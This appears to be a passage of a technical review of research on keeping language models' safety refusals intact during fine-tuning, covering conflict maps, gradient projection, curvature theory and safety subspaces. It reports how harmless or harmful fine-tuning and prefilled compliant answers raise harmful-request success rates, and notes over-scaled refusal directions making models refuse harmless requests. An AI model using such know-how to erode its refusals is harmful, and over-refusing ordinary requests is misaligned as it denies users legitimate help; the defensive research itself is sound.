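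Cai and colleagues conclude that the loss of ability comes mainly from updating a small group of high-conflict heads, and that skipping those heads avoids much of it. Another of their experiments on Llama tests this more directly. It trains a growing share of the heads, starting from either end of the ranking, and measures general ability:

| Share of heads trained | Lowest conflict first | Highest conflict first |
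|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.34 | 56.02 |
| 50% | 57.93 | 54.78 |
| 75% | 55.97 | 57.83 |
| 100% | 36.78 | 36.78 |

The 75 percent row contradicts the claim. General ability was 55.97 after freezing only the highest-conflict quarter of parameters and 57.83 after freezing only the lowest-conflict quarter. Differences in conflict can't explain why freezing either quarter prevented about 20 points of damage.

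Much of the collapse under full training was in mathematics. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 87.4 to 20.8 percent, and Qwen's fell from 91.0 to 24.2 percent, though Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than a point. In the examples Cai and colleagues give, the fully trained model answers without showing any working. Full training may have made the models stop writing out their reasoning, damage that need not come from any particular group of heads.

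### How well does the score predict damage?

Cai and colleagues also correlated each group's average C with the general ability lost per point of safety gained. The correlation was 0.95 on Llama and Mistral and 0.73 on Qwen. But each correlation is based on only four groups, and with that few, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.73, positive or negative, 27 percent of the time. The result is stronger when ability is measured by MMLU alone. Ranking the groups by C then gave the same order as ranking them by ability lost per point of safety gained on every model, though this is less surprising because C was itself computed from MMLU questions.

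Gradient conflict (O) alone was a poor predictor of the drop in MMLU score, with correlations of −0.13 on Llama, 0.52 on Qwen and 0.67 on Mistral. Sensitivity alone had a correlation of 0.96 on Llama but −0.10 on Qwen. Yet O alone was nearly as good as the combined score for choosing which quarter to train. Training the quarter with the lowest O gave general ability scores of 60.48 for Llama, 73.84 for Qwen and 33.06 for Mistral, slightly better than the combined score's choice on two of the three models.

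The map also depends on the reference data. When Cai and colleagues replaced MMLU with 100 GSM8K problems, the lowest-conflict quarter became the worst one to train in Llama, with a general ability score of 54.71. The third quarter was the best in Llama, at 62.05, and the second quarter was the best in Qwen. They suggest that switching off one head at a time underestimates the importance of the heads involved in reasoning, because other heads can compensate.

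Reducing the MMLU sample from 500 questions to 100 preserved the expected order on Llama but not on Qwen. With the smaller sample, training Qwen's highest-conflict quarter of heads left general ability almost as high as training the lowest-conflict quarter (73.89 against 74.71), and the resulting model was nearly nine points safer. With the larger sample, training the highest-conflict quarter had left general ability at only 54.83. A trainer using the smaller sample would have had little reason to freeze those heads.

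Computing the map also takes about a minute per head with 100 samples on an H800, a data-centre processor, so Llama's 1,024 heads would take about 17 hours.

### Projection as an alternative to selecting heads

Cai and colleagues combined CAST with PCGrad, using the MMLU questions to compute the gradient for general ability. Each cell gives general ability, then safety:

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
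|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, with PCGrad | 59.71 / 89.76 | 74.14 / 77.04 | 38.59 / 58.94 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, no projection | 61.34 / 92.62 | 73.29 / 81.50 | 32.54 / 65.14 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.80 / 89.65 | 74.17 / 80.38 | 36.52 / 65.37 |

PCGrad on all heads avoided most of the collapse seen in ordinary full training. On Mistral, it preserved more general ability than either version of head selection, though with less safety. On Qwen, adding head selection to PCGrad left general ability unchanged and raised safety by three points. Head selection clearly helped PCGrad preserve general ability only on Llama.

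Some of PCGrad's advantage may come from extra training data. Mistral's MMLU accuracy rose from 47.0 percent in the original model to 53.1 percent, which suggests that the model learned from the MMLU questions that PCGrad used to detect conflict.

The main experiments left out most of each model's weights, including the feed-forward layers. Cai and colleagues later applied CAST to the key and value matrices. On Llama, training the lowest-conflict quarter again led to a much higher general ability score than full training (45.61 against 24.37). On Mistral, it led to a lower score (24.33 against 32.79) but a safer model. These tests had no random quarter for comparison. CAST also worked on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, where general ability was 71.67 for the lowest-conflict quarter, 68.60 for the highest and 66.94 for full training.

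### Choosing what to freeze without measuring conflict

A conflict-based mask should also beat masks that need no second gradient. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) compared several of these while teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B. Aguilar measured old abilities by the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. The model learned about 99 percent of the facts in every case.

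| Frozen weights | Lowest accuracy on old tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.263 |
| All attention weights | 0.356 |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 |
| Attention and 35% chosen by drift-value | 0.502 |
| Attention and 35% chosen by Fisher information | 0.511 |
| Original model, before training | 0.577 |

Drift-value uses no gradients. It estimates how much a change to a weight would disturb the model's output from the typical size of the weight's input and how strongly later computation amplifies the change. The random mask achieved about half of drift-value's improvement over freezing attention alone, so a comparison with full training would have greatly overstated the selection rule's benefit.

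Aguilar also shows why freezing a computation's weights may not preserve it. If a frozen layer takes input from a trainable one, its inputs, and therefore its outputs, can change during training. In a small image network, cutting the connections from trainable to frozen neurons solved this problem. Without the cuts, when 70 percent of neurons were frozen, freezing carefully chosen neurons preserved less than freezing random ones. This matters most for methods that freeze weights to preserve what they compute, as some defences of safe behaviour do. CAST instead freezes heads because changing them is likely to do harm.

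A fixed mask can also become outdated. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, masks based on drift-value and Fisher information did equally well after 40 passes through the data, but the drift-value mask was ahead by 0.043 after 160. Recomputing the Fisher mask every 20 passes largely closed the gap. Three other models showed no clear difference. CAST computes its map once, before training, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the high-conflict heads may change during long fine-tuning.

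## Why can training cause damage when the gradients do not conflict?

The gradients of both objectives change over the many steps of training. So even if they do not conflict at the start, as in SafeGrad's measurements on harmless data, training on one objective can still harm the other.

### Two sources of damage

Suppose training on objective B moves the parameters from θ to θ + δ. The loss on objective A changes by

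L_A(θ + δ) − L_A(θ) = g_A·δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where g_A is A's gradient at θ, and H̄ is A's Hessian averaged along the straight line from θ to θ + δ, with more weight on points near the start. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* derives this split from Taylor's theorem. Unlike the first-order rule, it is exact for a displacement of any size, as long as the loss is smooth.

At a minimum of A's loss, g_A is zero, which leaves the cosine undefined, and all the damage comes from the second term.

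The second term grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose A's loss is ½λy², and training on B raises y from zero by η at each of n steps. The total damage to A is ½λn²η². Curvature within each step accounts for only ½λnη² of this. The rest is first-order damage, because A's gradient is no longer zero after the first step and conflicts with every later step. Over 100 steps, remeasuring A's gradient before each step would detect 99 percent of the damage as gradient conflict, while measuring it only at the start would detect none.

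### A worked example

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, that starts at the origin. A's loss is 50y² and B's loss is −x − 0.1xy, so A's loss starts at its minimum. B's gradient at the origin is (−1, 0), so the first training step on B changes only x, which has no effect on A's loss.

Away from the origin, however, B's gradient is (−1 − 0.1y, −0.1x), so as x grows, the steps also increase y. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. If the steps are small, x is about t and y is about 0.05t², so the damage to A is about 50 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴.

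| t | y | Damage to A | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 33 | −0.36 |

A conflict map made at the origin shows none of this, because neither parameter contributes to the inner product. A mask based on conflict would therefore not freeze y.

Projecting at every step does much better. With a learning rate of 0.1, y reaches 0.001 after two steps. A's gradient is then (0, 0.1), which conflicts with B's, and projection removes the y component from every later step. At t = 1 the damage is 0.00005, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary training at the same learning rate, and B makes almost as much progress. Adding A's gradient to B's would work about as well if the steps were small enough, because it keeps y near 0.001x. Both methods work because they use up-to-date information about A.

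In practice, noise limits how early a method can detect the conflict. Damage of size D along a direction with curvature λ gives A a gradient of length √(2λD). In the example λ is 100, so damage of 0.005 produces a gradient of length 1. If λ were 1, the same damage would produce a gradient of length 0.1, which noise could hide much more easily. Damage along a sharply curved direction is therefore easier to detect, although it also happens faster.

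### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this kind of drift explains why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. They measure damage to a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the drop in the average log-probability of the ideal responses. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher information for the skill is concentrated in a few directions, each with curvature of at least λ.
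- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component along those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning gradient changes along its own path in a way that pushes the parameters into those directions. The strength of this push, γ, is the length of F^½ P∇g g, where F is the Fisher matrix, P projects onto the sensitive directions and ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

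The worked example meets all three, with λ = 100 and γ = 1. Springer and colleagues prove that under this condition, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², once that growth outweighs any small initial overlap. Damage is roughly proportional to the square of that movement, so they conclude that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could look like a sudden failure.

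The analysis assumes that the original model is optimal for the skill, meaning that it gives every response the ideal probability, so the safety gradient is zero. A weaker assumption in an appendix also requires a zero gradient. Assuming a zero gradient is reasonable if the goal is to preserve the original model's behaviour, as with SafeGrad's KL loss. But a loss on refusals that someone else wrote will rarely start at its minimum, and the first-order term can then dominate early in training.

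The last step of the proof also has a gap, because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t and could cancel the damage. For example, suppose A's loss is replaced with 50(y − 0.05x²)². Its gradient and curvature at the origin are the same as before, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But its minima now lie along a curve that training on B follows almost exactly, so the damage at t = 2 is about 0.0002 instead of 2. Another appendix, which allows the sensitive directions to rotate, adds a requirement that would exclude this case, but its proof has the same t³ term. The condition therefore describes one way that damage can arise, but the proof doesn't show that damage must occur whenever the condition holds.

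### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated in every module. Some of this concentration is automatic because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Another model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama-3.2-3B. Alpaca is a public set of ordinary instructions, and earlier researchers picked the "selected" examples because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

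| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

For each run they also computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from the final change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the more damaging datasets from the milder ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage.

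These results support the second-order formula for damage better than they support the account of how the weights reached their final values. The score uses the final weights, so it would be high whether the movement came from curvature or from conflict at the first step. The experiments don't measure γ, and they don't track damage over time, which is necessary to test the t⁴ law. Two of the LoRA runs left Llama no more harmful than before, although Springer and colleagues call the degradation unavoidable.

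### Do first-order defences fail?

They argue more broadly that null-space projection, gradient filtering and other first-order defences protect the model only as it is at the start of training, even though training keeps changing it. They make an exception for projections that are continuously updated, and the worked example shows why that exception matters.

A projection computed once can stop the drift if the method applies it to every update. If the updates have no component along a fixed direction, their sum has none either. In the example, the curvature at the origin already shows that y is the sensitive direction, and removing the y component from every step reduces the damage to zero. The theorem assumes ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't cover this case. The method could still fail if other directions become sensitive later.

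Several existing defences work this way. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, which Springer and colleagues cite as an example of the problem, builds a fixed projection into the LoRA update so that the update doesn't change a layer's output for a set of harmful prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes its projection matrix once on the aligned model and applies it to each weight update during fine-tuning. As with Gradient Projection Memory, an exact projection in every trainable layer would keep the model's activations on the recorded prompts unchanged, however curved the fine-tuning loss was. The more likely weaknesses are layers that the projection doesn't cover, input directions that it drops as unimportant, and harmful requests unlike the recorded ones.

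Directions taken from loss gradients can go out of date sooner, as the factual scores from Sun and colleagues' DPO runs showed. The table also covers other refresh intervals and two other abilities.

| Directions remeasured | Short factual questions | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 |
| Never | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 |
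| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 |

Only the factual score improved steadily as the directions were measured more often. The general knowledge score was highest when the directions stayed fixed, so remeasuring them doesn't improve every score. These results don't suggest that repeated projection must fail.

### Refusals can break on low-conflict data

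In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation from earlier ones based on curvature, including that of Springer and colleagues. They first tested whether avoiding conflict is enough to protect refusals. They used two published selection methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. One method ranks examples by how closely their gradients align with the gradient of openly harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after they fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen examples.

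| Starting model | 100 random examples | Lowest conflict, method 1 | Lowest conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Trained on 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Before this fine-tuning, the success rates were 6.2 percent for the original model and zero for the other two. Selecting low-conflict examples usually reduced the damage but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the lowest-conflict examples may still conflict somewhat and conflict may appear during training.

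The updates were also large. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the original model's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. The quadratic term matters most when the weights move far, so a lower learning rate might have done much less harm.

Guo and colleagues also measured the curvature of the safety loss, and their results complicate the picture of safety as a sharp, brittle region. Like Springer and colleagues, they found that the Fisher information for refusals was concentrated in a few directions, but extra safety training had lowered the largest eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this renewed sharpness makes refusals fragile.

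However, the direction of cause and effect is unclear. The Fisher matrix is built from the gradients of the refusal loss, which are tiny when the model refuses with near certainty. The measured sharpness would therefore fall as a model learns to refuse and rise again once it stops refusing, even if sharpness played no part in the damage.

### Losing mathematics at a cosine near zero

The same question arises when both objectives are ordinary abilities. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. Yet in a separate run that trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close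 to zero throughout. This doesn't rule out conflict during the question-answering stage of the sequential run.

To locate the damage, the paper reset some weights to their values from before the question-answering stage, without further training. It chose neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during question answering, and had moved in opposite directions when the model was trained on each domain separately.

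| Units restored | Mathematics score | Share of the drop recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3%, random | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| 1.3%, chosen | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| 9.8%, chosen, including attention | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

A small part of the update therefore caused a large part of the loss, and question answering hardly depended on it. Without the opposite-direction criterion, recovery from the 1.3 percent rollback fell from 20.4 to 9.6 percent, so opposition between weight changes was informative even though the cosine over the whole model was not. The comparison with random units covers only the smaller rollback, and each training setup was run only once.

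Training the final model further on math alone raised its math score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and question answering improved slightly, and creative writing fell by about half a point. The best checkpoint came after 135 steps, compared with 180 in the original math stage, which is long for what the paper calls a short refresh, although most of the gain came early.

The evidence for curvature is more mixed. At the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 times as much along the rolled-back change as along random directions matched to it in size layer by layer, and 7.4 times as much as along random directions matched only in total size. With a smaller probe, the ratios were about 4 and 5. Midway through the question-answering stage, the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2, and at the checkpoint the paper used for the rollback, the curvature was negative.

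Damage depends on the first-order term, g_A·δ, and the average curvature along the whole path, but the paper measured neither. The results fit the idea that training on question answering moved the model in directions to which mathematics was sensitive, but they don't show how much of the 6.59-point drop came from curvature.

### Curvature-aware methods and their cost

A trainer could look for curvature coupling before any damage occurs. Springer and colleagues recommend estimating γ before training, although they consider that the curvature analysis takes too much computation at present. A large model's full Hessian is too big to store, but calculating γ requires only the Hessian's product with one vector. A trainer can estimate that product by comparing two gradients on the same batch, one at the current parameters and one after a small trial step. In the worked example, a trial step to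 x = 0.1 changes B's gradient from (−1, 0) to (−1, −0.01), which reveals the coming push along y. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* used a similar calculation on its 4-billion-parameter model, though the curvature estimate halved when the trial step was smaller.

Elastic Weight Consolidation uses curvature more cheaply by keeping one sensitivity value per parameter, but it ignores how parameters interact. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, account for some of those interactions and repair the model after fine-tuning. Their update is

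Δθ = H⁻¹g_harm

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H approximates the Hessian of the loss on the user's task. The update makes harmful text less likely, and the inverse Hessian shrinks it along directions where the task loss is sharply curved. For example, suppose the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two parameters, and g_harm is (1, 1). The update is then (0.01, 1). For the same first-order effect on harmful text, it raises the task loss through curvature about 25 times less than a step along (1, 1).

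On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning with LoRA had raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4 to 25.5 percent, and the repair lowered it to 3.0 percent. The loss on the user's task rose from 1.2 to 1.3. The repair was less effective when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Such attacks succeeded 63.0 percent of the time after the repair, compared with 78.4 percent before it and 47.4 percent for the original model. The main comparison does not include the update without the curvature correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

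The method is practical because it works only on the LoRA matrices, which have about 14 million parameters in this setup. Even for these, a full Hessian would have nearly 200 trillion entries, so Bach and colleagues use L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the inverse Hessian from a short history of parameter and gradient changes. A ten-step history would contain about 270 million numbers. For all 8 billion weights, a history of the same length would take about 320 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

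Another approach looks for flat regions during fine-tuning. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which roughly doubles the computation per step. Guo and colleagues compared it with ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA on the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples. The table shows the success rate of harmful requests.

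| Method | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

LoRA protected refusals better than ASAM without using curvature. It also kept MMLU at 63.2 percent after 5,000 examples, compared with 35.8 percent for ASAM.

Null-space projection is another less demanding alternative. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it to protect general abilities during safety training. For a layer of width d, each projection takes on the order of d³ operations. The layer's matrix multiplications take about as many for a sequence of d tokens, so projection adds relatively little computation when batches are large.

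Curvature information doesn't guarantee a better result during training either. In the four-domain experiments of *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, a curvature-guided method called CGPO scored 61.93 on mathematics and averaged 65.30 across the domains. Ordinary joint training scored higher on both measures, with 64.80 on mathematics and an average of 65.62.

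## Is safety behaviour separate enough from other abilities to be located in the weights?

Freezing or projection could protect safety with little effect on other abilities if some directions in parameter space affected safe behaviour and little else. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for identifying a safety region in the parameters. Changing the region must change safety and leave other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful prompts must lead to the same region. Researchers disagree most about whether other abilities stay intact.

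### Compact is not the same as separate

Much of the evidence comes from singular value decomposition, which splits a gradient or weight-change matrix into pairs of input and output directions ranked by strength, or singular value. Researchers loosely call a matrix low-rank if a few pairs account for nearly all of the sum of its squared entries.

A low-rank safety signal need not be specific to safety. Suppose a model has two parameters, its safety loss depends only on x + y, and its mathematics loss depends only on x. Every safety gradient is then a multiple of (1, 1), but a step in that direction also changes the mathematics loss. A step along (0, 1) changes only the safety loss, but this direction cannot be identified from safety gradients alone. Those gradients would be the same if the mathematics loss also depended only on x + y, in which case no safety-specific direction would exist.

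### One refusal can restore safety

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged models by fine-tuning them, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal selected from 256 candidates. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
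| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair hardly affected other skills. When Llama was trained on school mathematics along with the harmful examples, its accuracy in mathematics was 84.7 percent both before and after the repair.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues decomposed the gradient of a refusal in each weight matrix. The 20 largest singular values accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient's squared length, depending on the model, although the matrices have thousands of directions. They also compared the directions of a single refusal's gradient with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means one set of directions contains the other. This is the basis for the claim that one example nearly spans the safety directions. Safety-preserving fine-tuning also relies on that claim.

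Some of the concentration is due to the examples' length. Each token adds only one pair of directions to a matrix's gradient, so the gradient from a 50-token example has at most 50 non-zero singular values. A short answer to a mathematics problem would also have a low-rank gradient. The tables in *Safety at One Shot* include no gradients from ordinary examples, so they don't show that refusal gradients are unusually concentrated or that their directions differ from those of other gradients.

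The repair experiments give better evidence about separation, but that evidence is mixed. At the right strength, the repair left general knowledge and conversation scores almost unchanged. But adding the main refusal directions to the weights at more than 1.2 times the standard strength made the model start refusing harmless requests, and its task performance fell quickly. Training on more safety examples also reduced task performance. The refusals of harmless requests suggest that the directions encourage refusal in general, and that harmful requests probably reach the threshold for refusal first.

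The choice of example also mattered. On a damaged Llama-2 model, an example of a general refusal reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 95.2 percent to zero, while an example of refusing to write malware reduced it to 16.4 percent.

### Directions from the alignment update

Researchers can also look for safety behaviour without using gradients, by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version. Perin, Chen and colleagues did this in *LoX* (2025) for a Llama-2 model that they had trained on 65,600 human preferences. They decomposed the change in each weight matrix and found that its six strongest directions were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point.

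Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX), exaggerates the change along those directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α P_k ΔW

Here ΔW is the alignment update, P_k projects onto its k strongest output directions, and α was 1.25 in the main tests. The table shows the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
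| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Training the model to be "absolutely obedient" | 84.3% | 42.3% |

LoX did less well in other tests. On a Llama-2 model aligned with only 22,500 preferences, it raised the attack success rate after obedience training from 69.3 to 81.3 percent. On Mistral models fine-tuned on Alpaca, it lowered the rate by only three percentage points.

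Perin and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning to erosion of the safety directions. Their evidence is that these directions make up a smaller share of the total change from the base model after fine-tuning than before it. But that share would also fall if fine-tuning added change elsewhere and left the safety directions untouched. The directions also aren't specific to safety, since extrapolating too far along them produced meaningless text, and one Mistral model needed a smaller α for this reason.

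### Is safety a narrow valley?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, treated the whole weight difference as a single alignment direction. They measured how far they could move a model along it before safety failed, and compared this with moving the model along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Tolerated step, alignment direction | Tolerated step, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
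| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The AsFT paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin that runs along the alignment direction. Its method penalises the part of a fine-tuning update orthogonal to this direction. On a news-classification task with up to 20 percent harmful data, the method lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 21.5 to 4.1 percent, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

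It is less clear that the alignment direction itself is responsible for the effect. Harmful updates had an average cosine of only 0.0006 with it, so harmful fine-tuning doesn't reverse the alignment update as a whole. A reversal confined to a few strong directions, as LoX proposes, could still be too small to show up in this cosine. If the alignment direction is a single vector, more than 99.9999 percent of a harmful update's squared length is orthogonal to it, so a penalty on the orthogonal part restrains nearly the whole update, much like a limit on how far the weights can move.

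Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and harmful responses remained common. This result fits their account, but it would also occur if there was almost no movement in that direction to penalise. A penalty on the entire update would be a better comparison.

### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Gradient projection is compatible with AsFT's results because the two involve different vectors. Gradient projection makes updates orthogonal to a safety gradient, the direction in which the safety loss currently rises. AsFT's results suggest that steps are dangerous when they are orthogonal to the alignment direction, which is the direction in which earlier training moved the model.

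Suppose a model has three parameters, x, y and z, and alignment training moved only x. Near the aligned model, the safety loss is y + 50y², so z has no effect on it. The alignment direction is (1, 0, 0) and the safety gradient at the aligned model is (0, 1, 0). A step of 0.1 along y is orthogonal to the alignment direction and raises the safety loss by 0.6. Projecting updates off the safety gradient removes this step but still allows movement along x and z. AsFT penalises movement along both y and z.

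AsFT has an advantage if the safety loss is instead 50y², as in the earlier curvature example. Projection then has no effect until y has moved, while AsFT restrains y from the first step. However, AsFT also restrains z, which was harmless.

Most orthogonal directions may well be harmless. A random direction is also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, yet earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes to their weights. The harmful directions were dangerous because they came from training on harmful data.

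### Directions that help any kind of learning

None of these experiments tests whether the proposed safety directions also matter for useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using two Llama and three Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment update.

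The experiment had two controls. One replaced the strongest directions with a random selection of the alignment update's singular directions, and the other used directions from a random matrix. When the number of directions was the same, all three versions kept about the same share of the fine-tuning update's squared length, so differences in behaviour can't come from the size of the change.

The table shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect on mathematics accuracy or harmfulness remained with half the directions kept, calculated from the published scores. "Random" means the random selection of directions from the alignment update.

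| Model | Mathematics, strongest | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, strongest | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |

The strongest alignment directions made both useful and harmful fine-tuning more effective, so they are not specific to safety. On four of the five models, their advantage over random directions was larger for harmful learning than for useful learning, and on Llama-2-7B it was about three times as large. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that these directions amplify both equally. The mathematics figures are rough, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy rose by only seven points in total.

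Next they trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers and removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the strongest alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. General knowledge scores stayed level and the models rarely refused harmless requests, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains the results.

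### Which updates resemble each other?

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the strongest alignment directions. If so, one would expect alignment training and harmful fine-tuning to use similar directions, since they push safety in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by finding the strongest directions of each update, enough to hold a chosen share of its squared length, and computing

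overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w)

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the two sets of directions, and kᵥ and k_w are their numbers. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. In d dimensions, random subspaces have an average overlap of max(kᵥ, k_w)/d.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair. The most similar were the useful and harmful updates in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates in models that the researchers had trained only on safe answers. The pattern held across layers and when the researchers used direct preference optimisation for the safety training.

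The overlap measure shows whether two updates use the same directions, but not whether they agree or conflict. With one direction on each side, for example, the overlap is the squared cosine, so cosines of 1 and −1 both give an overlap of 1. Useful and harmful fine-tuning also started from the same weights and used similar training settings, which may have made their updates more alike. A small safety-specific component could also exist without making any pair of updates the most similar overall.

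### How the findings fit together

The positive and negative results are partly about different things. A refusal gradient describes one small step from the current weights, while an alignment update is the sum of many steps on data chosen for several purposes. The aligned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 47 percent of the mathematics problems and the base model 21 percent, so the alignment update changed more than safety behaviour.

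Training the two Llama base models on safe answers alone lowered their harmfulness scores only from 4.13 to 3.41 and from 4.27 to 3.54, on a scale from 1 to 5. This training was supposed to produce an update that isolated safety, but the models learned rather little safe behaviour from it.

How much a projection removes also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that projection defences are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of useful learning. Their test removed up to 99 percent of the directions in every weight matrix, while SafeGrad removes a single direction from the whole parameter space. One-sided projection needs a reliable safety gradient and a user gradient that keeps most of its length after projection, but it doesn't need a safety-specific subspace.

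Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, provide the strongest evidence for separation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks and projected the weight change onto a low-rank subspace derived from the model's internal activity on 128 harmful requests. They then added only the projected part of the change to the original model.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions |
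|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Full safety change | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Random entries dropped, rest enlarged | 98% | 20.0 | 45.9 |
| Low-rank part only | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The low-rank part of the change produced the full gain in refusals without damaging other abilities, so much of the damage was separable from the safety gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the subspace is isolated from general abilities. However, a smaller change of any kind might do less damage, so to establish this they would also need to test a random subspace of the same size and a scaled-down version of the full change.

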